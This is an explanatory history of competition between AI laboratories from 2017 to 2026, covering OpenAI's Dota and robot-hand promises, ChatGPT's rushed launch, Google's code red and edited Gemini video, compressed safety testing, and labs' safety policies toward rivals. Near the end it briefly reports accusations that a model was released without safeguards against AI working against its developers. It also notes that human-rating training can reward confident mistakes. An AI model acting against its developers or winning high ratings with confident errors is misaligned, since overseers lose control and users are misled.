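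The hand solved the hardest scrambles in about 20% of attempts and easier ones in about 60%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the field, objected that the presentation led people to think a neural network had worked out how to solve the cube. A conventional algorithm planned the moves, and the network only carried them out. In the main tests, the cube also contained sensors that tracked its faces. OpenAI had disclosed all this, but Marcus was right that "solving" was misleading. The achievement was in handling the cube, which is difficult for a robot but less impressive to the public.

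By July 2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had worked on the robot hand, explained that research moved faster in areas with plenty of data.

### Promises and deliveries

OpenAI's updates to Musk contain dated promises for both projects, which makes it possible to compare them with the results.

| Date of update | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2017 | Solve one-against-one Dota 2 in a month | Public win on 11 August 2017, a month late; other players soon beat the bot |
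| 12 June 2017 | One of three robot-hand tricks, including the cube, in six months | Cube in October 2019, 22 months late |
| 20 July 2017 | Cube on the physical hand in September | October 2019, about two years late |
| 17 December 2018 | A tournament in early 2019 on an unrestricted game, open to any professional team | One match, against OG, on 13 April 2019, with 17 of 117 heroes |
| 17 December 2018 | Cube, pen tricks and Chinese balls in early 2019 | Cube only, in October 2019 |

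OpenAI's dates for Dota 2 were off by weeks, and its dates for the robotic hand were off by up to two years. The robotics team had a simulated hand solving the Rubik's Cube by July 2017, but progress in simulation was little help in predicting when a physical hand would solve it. OpenAI only approximately met its date for the five-player game, and did so by keeping the restrictions it had promised to remove.

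The promises did little to reassure Musk. Nine days after Altman's December 2018 update, he gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change. Other funders were more interested. In early March 2019, five weeks before the OG match, Altman wrote that OpenAI was discussing a multibillion-dollar investment.

### What carried over to other research

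OpenAI Five's main contribution to language models was probably experience in running very large training jobs. Szymon Sidor, one of the researchers who set its direction, said in 2017 that the Dota team spent only a few person-weeks on machine-learning science and far more on engineering. Jakub Pachocki, who set the direction with him, later led the development of the language model GPT-4 and became OpenAI's chief scientist. The project's learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, limits how far one update can change a network's behaviour. OpenAI later used it to train language models on human ratings.

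Work outside Dota also led OpenAI to believe in scale. In the Y Combinator interview, Brockman described a network that had learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and had also learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A slightly smaller network did not show this second effect, and he already wanted to see what a larger one would do. In February 2019, two months before the OG match, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write short stories. OpenAI would therefore probably have tried larger language models without Dota, though it might have been slower to run them well.

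Much of the remaining work on games stopped. In December 2018 Altman planned for part of the Dota team to solve the one-against-one game again, using a system that learned to predict the game's future states. OpenAI said in April 2019 that it would keep using Dota for research, but it published no result from such a system. It had already reused its Dota training software for a project in which a robot hand turned a block to a chosen position.

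DeepMind was already working on proteins while it prepared AlphaStar. In 2018 it entered its protein program, AlphaFold, in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers give teams the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. The teams predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. AlphaFold came first that December, the same month as AlphaStar's private matches.

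DeepMind could not choose the proteins, the date or the scoring in CASP, and it could not keep a poor result private. A good score was also closer to a useful result, because biologists need protein structures. But the contest measured only how accurate predictions were relative to other teams' predictions and to experimental results, so DeepMind could win in 2018 and Hassabis could still decide that the program was not good enough.

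## ChatGPT and Google's emergency response, 2020 to 2023

The laboratories scheduled the game matches of 2016 to 2019 and helped write the rules. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could type a question to a language model and get an answer. ChatGPT had no opponent or final score. People judged it by trying it, and the clearest sign of its success was the number of users.

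Products gave executives more control over milestones and gave research leads less. A small team can prepare for a match, and most of the costs stop when the match ends, but a popular product costs more every week. Altman said the average ChatGPT conversation cost "single-digit cents" in computing, which probably came to millions of dollars a week, according to *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a February 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times. A product can also earn money, embarrass the company or take customers from its existing business, so chief executives rarely leave decisions about products to researchers.

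### What the laboratories held back

OpenAI had been selling developers access to its language model GPT-3 since 2020. Hassabis had doubted that language models could lead to general intelligence, because they learn from text without contact with the things the words refer to. GPT-3 made him reconsider, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Competition Overrides Safety And Undermines Single Actor Governance* (2026), a digest of an interview with his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby. DeepMind's leaders had looked down on OpenAI's approach as "all brute force and no intelligence", in Mallaby's words (quoted in *Book review*).

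By the autumn of 2022 DeepMind had a chatbot, Sparrow, which it had described in a paper but not opened to the public. Hassabis later said that every major laboratory had a system equivalent to ChatGPT and that OpenAI simply released its system first, according to The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022*. Sparrow, Google's LaMDA and Anthropic's Claude all existed by that autumn, so he was at least roughly right, though as a competitor he had reason to play down OpenAI's achievement.

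Google had shown LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation, at its developer conference in May 2021. The company worried that the model made things up and could produce offensive text, and it let the public try only a restricted version until ChatGPT appeared. In December 2022 Jeff Dean told staff that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up. Android Authority pointed out that Google also had a commercial reason to wait, since its own chatbot could take business from its search advertising.

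Both reasons favoured waiting, so the delay alone doesn't show which mattered more. Google's later behaviour is better evidence. The company opened a chatbot based on LaMDA to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's release, although the model still made things up. Google's concern about accuracy may have been sincere, but it no longer prevented a release once a competitor had succeeded.

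Google also lost staff because it held LaMDA back. Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 to found Character.AI, which opened a chatbot to the public more than two months before ChatGPT was released.

Anthropic had a version of Claude ready about three months before ChatGPT, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by roughly six months. He said it was unsure whether the model was safe and whether it wanted to be the one to "kick off a race". This timeline is consistent with NDTV's date of March 2023 for Claude's launch. Amodei has since called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

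Anthropic kept a working chatbot private despite strong commercial reasons to launch it, and launched after another company had started the race. This fits Amodei's account, but a small company that needed more time to finish its product might have done the same. Amodei also gave these explanations afterwards, and a reputation for caution helps Anthropic sell its products.

### Turning a language model into a chatbot

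A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. OpenAI already had a method for turning such a model into an assistant. People first wrote good replies for it to imitate. They then compared different replies from the model, and OpenAI trained a second network to give every reply a score that fitted their choices:

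chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of replies A and B, and e is about 2.718. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more likely. The method rewards what people like, so a confident mistake can score well if the person comparing the replies doesn't notice it.

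ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), which draws on interviews with four OpenAI staff members, traces the idea for a conversational interface to WebGPT, a December 2021 project that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team considered narrowing the product to meetings, writing or coding, but OpenAI co-founder John Schulman wanted to keep it broad.

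About 50 friends and relatives of the staff tried a prototype of the chatbot, and only about one in ten used it daily. Altman and his colleagues decided that autumn to shelve the chatbot and focus on specialised tools, according to a Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025).

### The decision to release ChatGPT

In mid-November 2022, an executive told OpenAI's staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. The order confused some of them, because they had spent the year working on GPT-4, a much stronger model that was nearly ready. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots. It released ChatGPT 13 days after the order.

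Accounts differ on why OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT. Mallaby, as summarised in *Book review*, attributes the rush to a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Reuters gave a largely similar account in a June 2026 report carried by Inside Retail, citing four sources who said that rumours of Anthropic's project spurred Altman to order a chatbot as quickly as possible. Officials had previously considered a March 2023 launch.

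Christina Kim and Liam Fedus, who worked on the models at OpenAI, gave The Verge a different explanation. They recalled that others had wanted to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product, but said Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release. They said he and Altman thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Forbes reported that OpenAI also acted because the specialised tools had failed to catch on inside the company and because image generators such as Stable Diffusion had made AI suddenly popular.

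The New York Times article is the best evidence on motive because it appeared only about two months after the launch, before anyone had reason to write a history of the race. Its anonymous sources said that some executives feared rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4. The executives also thought that releasing an older model would bring in feedback they could use to improve the new one. The article did not name Anthropic as the rival they feared.

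These accounts are mostly compatible. Schulman's team had already built most of the product, and several people wanted to release something. The rumour best explains why they had two weeks to release it. Kim and Fedus may never have heard the rumour, and OpenAI had little reason to publicise that it had set its timetable because of one.

The rumour was partly true. Anthropic had a chatbot, as Reuters' sources say OpenAI had heard, but was not about to launch it. Anthropic had kept Claude private partly to avoid starting a race, so OpenAI had to guess at its plans.

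### What the staff and the board knew

OpenAI does not seem to have expected ChatGPT to be a hit. Most guesses in an internal poll ranged from 10,000 to 50,000 users, and colleagues called one suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch, according to a report in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). The team spent much of its two weeks testing for security problems, which it had not done before.

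ChatGPT passed a million users within five days and 30 million within about two months. In December 2022 Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced on Twitter that it had reached 2 million, and Altman, the chief executive, asked him to delete the post. Altman worried that too much excitement would provoke regulators or raise expectations for later models. This was a change from 2017, when OpenAI wanted as much attention as it could get for its Dota 2 win.

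OpenAI's outside directors were not told about ChatGPT's launch in advance. (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board.) Helen Toner, a director who later voted to dismiss Altman, said on a 2024 podcast that they found out from Twitter, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. She repeated this in testimony for Musk's lawsuit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) places this concern during preparations for the launch, but if Toner is right, the directors must have raised it afterwards.

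Toner had fallen out with Altman, and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so neither is neutral. But their accounts agree, and Toner's has stayed the same since 2024. If they are right, the outside directors had no chance to weigh the risks of the release beforehand.

### Google's code red

Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google declared a "code red", which put its response to ChatGPT ahead of other work. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disrupted the plans of many groups, and the company reassigned staff to build AI products in time for a conference expected in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. Some of these staff came from Trust and Safety, which deals with abuse and harmful content. The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai recalls Google’s ‘code red’ moment as ChatGPT shook the company* says that managers asked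 teams to pause existing projects.

Pichai also invited Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, back for several meetings, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*. Both had given up their executive jobs in 2019. Brin worked to motivate the staff, as he did again in 2026, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026).

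Google then planned more than 20 new products for 2023 and a demonstration of a search engine with chatbot features, according to The New York Times (2023), which cited a slide presentation and two unnamed people. Managers also wanted generative AI in every major Google service with over a billion users within months, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Decoder. These targets specified how many products to change and how soon, but not what problem the AI should solve in each one. AI summaries in Google's search engine later included advice to eat glue and rocks, according to Fortune (2025).

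Google changed its internal reviews to fit the schedule. The January presentation described a faster route, the "Green Lane", through the required fairness and ethics checks for new AI products, and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google accepted in a release. Before it had a competing product to launch, Google had thus given up some of the caution that had kept LaMDA private.

### The Bard announcement

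Pichai announced Google's chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, before the public could use it. Microsoft unveiled a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology the next day, according to KubeDojo's *Chapter 59*.

Google's advertisement for Bard contained a factual error. When asked which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old, Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. Reporters and astronomers pointed out the error within two days, and the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion on 8 February.

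The mistake was easy to check, and Google had chosen this answer itself from everything Bard could produce, so the most likely explanation is haste. But the fall in Google's share price is a poor measure of Bard's quality, because investors were also judging whether Microsoft could threaten Google's search business. Microsoft's demonstration that week also contained errors, including misstated figures from a clothing company's accounts, but few people noticed them for several days.

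Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, so Bard compared less favourably with OpenAI's models than it would have in February.

### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

Until 2023, Google funded two large AI laboratories that developed separate language models. On 20 April 2023, Pichai merged them into Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Dean, who had led Google's research division, became chief scientist. The merger let Google put its researchers and compute behind one model, Gemini. If Sutskever was right in 2017 that most progress comes from single large experiments, maintaining two separate efforts had been an inefficient way to compete with OpenAI.

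Hassabis ran the combined laboratory with "strike teams", a method he had brought to DeepMind from video game development. He moved researchers from their own projects onto shared code with defined goals, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). They lost much of their freedom to follow open-ended ideas. Hassabis told Mallaby around this time that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

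DeepMind also gave up what remained of its independence from Google. When it sold itself in 2014, Hassabis wanted an independent board to have the final say on how Google released AI. The board met only once, in 2015, and Musk chaired the meeting shortly before he helped found OpenAI. DeepMind then negotiated with Google for three years over a replacement. Mallaby told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that the talks failed because Google would not give outsiders power over its technology. By 2023 Hassabis was responsible for Google's answer to ChatGPT and no longer had an independent board to consult.

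Gemini overtook OpenAI's models on benchmarks about two and a half years after the merger, and in December 2025 Altman declared a code red of his own. The merger probably helped, since it ended the duplication. But Google also had far more money and its own AI chips, so it is unclear from the later results how much of the recovery came from reorganising.

### The edited Gemini video

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 with a six-minute video in which the model appeared to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw. Google's staff had actually given the model still images and typed prompts. In one scene, the person silently makes three gestures and Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors. Staff had shown the model all three gestures together and added a hint that it was a game.

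In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but did not mention the still images or the typed prompts. It published many of the real prompts in a separate post for developers. Oriol Vinyals, who had led AlphaStar and now helped lead Gemini, said that the prompts and answers were real and that the video was meant to inspire developers. His defence is partly fair, because Gemini did recognise the game. But recognising a game from three selected pictures and a hint is much easier than following live video without a hint.

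The AlphaStar dispute had also concerned details of what the system received, but professional players and outside analysts could examine recorded games. Outsiders could not try Gemini Ultra, the most powerful version, until February 2024, so for two months they depended on Google's account of it. Pichai and Hassabis announced the launch under their own names, though it is unclear who approved the edits to the video. The edits made the demonstration more impressive, but Google lost some credibility when reporters described how it had made the video.

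### Restraint or early release

Mallaby argues that consumers' embrace of ChatGPT destroyed the incentives for "gradualism", laboratories' previously cautious approach to releases. Hassabis agrees, saying the launch started a "ferocious commercial pressure race" that nobody was prepared for. He had wanted to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and use it for science. In AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, Sarah Myers West, who directs a policy research group, calls the competition a race to the bottom. She worries that companies release products before anyone fully understands how they behave.

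The earlier restraint was less consistent than this account suggests. In 2022, Meta had publicly released the language models BlenderBot, which flopped, and Galactica, which it withdrew after three days. Character.AI's chatbot was also open to anyone. None of these prompted an emergency response from Google. ChatGPT changed rivals' behaviour because its popularity made waiting look risky.

OpenAI justifies early release by arguing that outsiders find problems its staff miss. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that ChatGPT was a "research preview" intended partly to iron out flaws with the public's help. A million users will find more flaws than 50 friends and relatives would. Within weeks, OpenAI was using their feedback to correct faults such as long-winded answers. The feedback improved accuracy much less, and accuracy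 was still one of the product team's main problems two years later.

ChatGPT's public release also alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, according to TIME. Laboratories had published papers on their language models since before 2020, but legislators learn much less about what a system can do from reading a paper than from using the system for an hour. This benefit did not require a two-week deadline, though, and OpenAI's executives do not appear to have had it in mind when they set one.

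OpenAI had considered launching its assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4, so the rumour probably brought the release forward by about four months and gave the public a weaker model first. That was arguably safer than starting with GPT-4, because users and officials had time to get used to the technology. The earlier release also meant that Google began cutting its reviews in January instead of the spring. Anthropic's restraint affected the timing even less, since ChatGPT appeared only three months after Claude was ready. Amodei told TIME that he suspected holding Claude back was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

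## Release dates, safety testing and promises about rivals, 2018 to 2026

In its 2018 Charter, published more than four years before it rushed out ChatGPT, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

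### Why the promise is hard to apply

OpenAI has never announced that a competitor met this condition. To do so, it would have to estimate a rival's chance of success from outside, and laboratories hide their best work from each other. In 2022 OpenAI could not find out whether Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot, which is a much easier question. There is also no agreed test for AGI, which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

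The rival must also be ahead. Suppose OpenAI gives a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and gives itself 65%. The rival meets the better-than-even test, but OpenAI can still expect to get there first, so it keeps competing. The rival may sincerely believe that it is ahead instead. Laboratories are often too optimistic about their own projects, as OpenAI was about its robot hand, so several could each think they were ahead.

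OpenAI would also have to judge whether the rival was "value-aligned", a term the Charter doesn't define. In 2017 OpenAI's founders had feared that Demis Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so they would probably have ruled out DeepMind, the most obvious candidate at the time.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit output or divide up a market. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action may deter laboratories from cooperating on safety. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to explain what coordination the law permits. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival is probably less of a problem than its promise to help that rival, because a company can usually stop competing on its own but can't share plans and compute without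 an agreement.

Investment makes the promise even harder to keep. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure, quotes Greg Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Investors who had put billions of dollars into the company presumably hoped OpenAI would be the one to build it. OpenAI had also argued in the same Charter that it must stay at the cutting edge to have any influence, which gives it a reason to keep competing until the moment it is supposed to stop.

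In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI but omitted the Charter's promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This covers more situations than the Charter did, but it doesn't specify what would trigger collaboration or commit OpenAI to stop competing. Altman also promised to be transparent about when and why the company's principles change, but did not mention the omission. OpenAI left the Charter on its website, so it is unclear whether the Charter's promise still applies.

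### GPT-4o and Google's conference

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that people could talk to and ask about things they showed it. Google's annual developer conference opened the next day. The Information wrote that OpenAI may have drawn some attention away from Google, and that its model could now do what Google had pretended to show in the edited Gemini video six months earlier.

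GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example by teaching users to build biological weapons. In the best account of the testing, a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a May launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and the team did the tests in a single week, despite complaints.

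OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously on the company's side, said that a week was long enough for the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". He had expected the problem, and in April he, Murati and others agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already checked. The team rehearsed the tests for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

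Both sides therefore agree that the launch date was set first and that the testing took a week, but they disagree about whether a week was enough. The fallback plan is OpenAI's best argument, because it meant a bad result would not have forced the company to choose between cancelling the launch and releasing a dangerous model. But the plan could only work if people recognised a bad result in time, and the team had warned the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that it would have little time to analyse them.

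The Post's report doesn't explain why the leaders chose May. The claim that Altman wanted to beat Google comes from lawsuits. The *First Amended Complaint* in Raine v. OpenAI, a case over the suicide of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024. It says Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on the 14th, and that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It cites no document or witness for either allegation. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation about safety staff in similar words, but the repetition is not independent evidence.

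The Raine complaint also goes beyond its sources. It says OpenAI compressed months of planned testing into a week, but the Post reported only the week, not that months had been planned. It presents a remark by William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, about "rushed and not very solid" safety work as if it followed from the GPT-4o launch. Saunders had resigned that February, so he was describing earlier products. Google's conference probably did influence OpenAI's date, since Google had announced the conference well in advance and OpenAI launched one day before it. But the evidence that Altman had originally planned a much later release is weak.

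More time for testing might not have revealed the weakness at the centre of the Raine case. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions safely when each test was a single question. When OpenAI later tested it with conversations of several turns, the score fell to 73.5%. Further weeks of single-question tests would also have missed this problem. A rushed team is less likely to design a better test, but the choice of test mattered here at least as much as how long testing lasted.

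Murati later testified about another attempt to avoid a safety check. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that she said Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews releases. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". She now runs a competing company, but she testified under oath. If she is right, Altman had moved far from his 2015 plan to require the board of directors' consent before releasing dangerous technology.

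### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a model that reasoned through problems before answering. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says some testers had less than a week, which one of them called "reckless".

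Neither these figures nor the one-week figure for GPT-4o came from a named person, although OpenAI's anonymous representative confirmed the GPT-4o figure. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said on the record that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, but he gave no figures. METR, an outside organisation that tests models for OpenAI, said it had "relatively little time" with o3, and less than with the earlier model o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. METR's statement is the most reliable evidence that testing got shorter, because METR depends on OpenAI for early access and had little to gain from complaining.

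Comparing six months with a few days exaggerates the change. GPT-4's six months included further training to make the model behave more safely, while the few days for o3 were the time some testers had with the model. OpenAI also tested "checkpoints", versions of a model still in training. This lets testers start earlier, so the gap between the end of training and the release can shrink without reducing testing time. A former employee called it bad practice to release a model that differed from the one people had tested. OpenAI answered that the tested and released versions were almost identical.

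Another criticism in the report concerns how thorough the tests were, rather than how many days they took. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models to estimate what a determined person could get out of them, for instance about biological weapons, but it did so only for older, weaker models. This criticism is easier to check because it doesn't depend on anonymous testers. OpenAI's public safety report on o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

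When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the shorter testing, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that even inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept its promises.

Laboratories also published some safety reports after releasing the models they described. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card, a short document on a model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. Google said the March version was experimental. OpenAI launched its research agent, Deep Research, on 2 February 2025 and published its safety report on 25 February. xAI released Grok 4 that July and its model card in August. When a report is late, outsiders can't examine the results until the public is already using the model.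 A late report doesn't prove that the testing was late, because a company can finish its tests before release and write them up afterwards.

Writing the report is also the easiest step to postpone when a rival is about to launch, because the product doesn't depend on it. Since January 2026, a California law has removed much of the freedom to delay by requiring large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day they deploy it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework explaining how it complies with this law and with European rules.

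### What laboratories may do when a rival is less careful

Several companies have written policies on what they will do if a competitor takes more risk. Most rest on the idea of marginal risk, the extra danger that one more system adds. If a rival has already released a model that helps people attack computer networks and has no safeguards, attackers can use that one, so a second company's safeguards prevent less harm.

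OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, allows it to lower its own requirements in a capability area if a rival develops or releases a system there with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that last claim.

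The requirement to stay stricter than the rival limits a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent a large drop. Suppose safeguards were scored out of ten, with OpenAI at 9 and a careless rival at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4. If the rival had the same rule, it couldn't respond by going lower, so the two would not keep undercutting each other. But the least careful company would still determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

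OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this baseline risk affected a decision, so competitors' behaviour could lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review without outsiders knowing.

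A policy's wording also matters in disputes that don't involve rivals. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity, and safety experts accused the company of releasing it without safeguards that its framework required against a model working against its developers' intentions. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed that the framework required them. The framework does call for a report on such safeguards whenever a model reaches "High" in any area. But it lists this as a "potential response" in a table row about models that act on their own for long periods, so the text gives some support to both readings.

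Anthropic's policy has changed more. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording. The policy allowed an exception because of others' behaviour only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that was passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

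On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (also quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own safety plans, and adds an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". TIME reported that the new policy committed Anthropic to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The appendix is still in *Responsible Scaling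 Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the least specific of the three. Google describes the framework's safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own decision to adopt them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

| Policy | Condition | What the company does | Limits |
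|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI before OpenAI | Stops competing and assists the rival | Details agreed case by case |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, rigorously confirmed | May lower its own requirements in that area | No meaningful rise in overall risk; public acknowledgement; stays stricter than the rival |
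| Anthropic policy 1.0, 2023 | A reckless actor is likely to cause imminent global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions | Consults governments; makes its case publicly where possible |
| Anthropic policy 2.0, 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating serious risk | May lower its safeguards | Acknowledges the overall risk; urges the US government to regulate |
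| Anthropic policy 3.0, 2026 (as TIME reported it) | Anthropic leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Delays development | Its own leaders judge both conditions |
| Google DeepMind framework, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | May not adopt its own recommendations | None specific to rivals |

OpenAI's 2018 promise applies when it is behind and Anthropic's 2026 promise applies when it is ahead, so the two could work well together if Anthropic were clearly leading and close to AGI. OpenAI would stop competing, and Anthropic could slow down without OpenAI overtaking it. But both companies would have to accept that Anthropic was in front, and other competitors have made no such promise.

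Anthropic's critics objected mainly to the broken pledge. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the change as Anthropic going back on its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader quotes an earlier essay in favour of such policies, which promised to delay AI development if necessary, without making this conditional on what others did. But the essay also warned that partial enforcement could put responsible developers at a disadvantage.

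Anthropic faced a real problem, since a company that pauses alone may just hand the lead to a less careful one. But competitors were already a threat when it made the pledge in 2023. A promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one as keeping it became harder. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the revision the policy's most significant update yet.

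### Models held back in 2025 and 2026

Laboratories have nevertheless continued to delay or restrict some models. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. Altman wrote in 2026 that the worry was misplaced in retrospect but led OpenAI to its strategy of releasing systems gradually and learning from their use.

In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to allow more safety tests. Chinese companies were releasing strong open-weight models at the time. OpenAI released its model on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned date. That short delay was reasonable, because OpenAI could not recall the model once people had downloaded it.

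Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected companies and organisations that maintain or protect important software, which meant giving up most of the sales that its strongest model could have brought in. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the loss. It still kept building more powerful systems, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, assesses the later Claude Mythos 5 as well as models it had not released.

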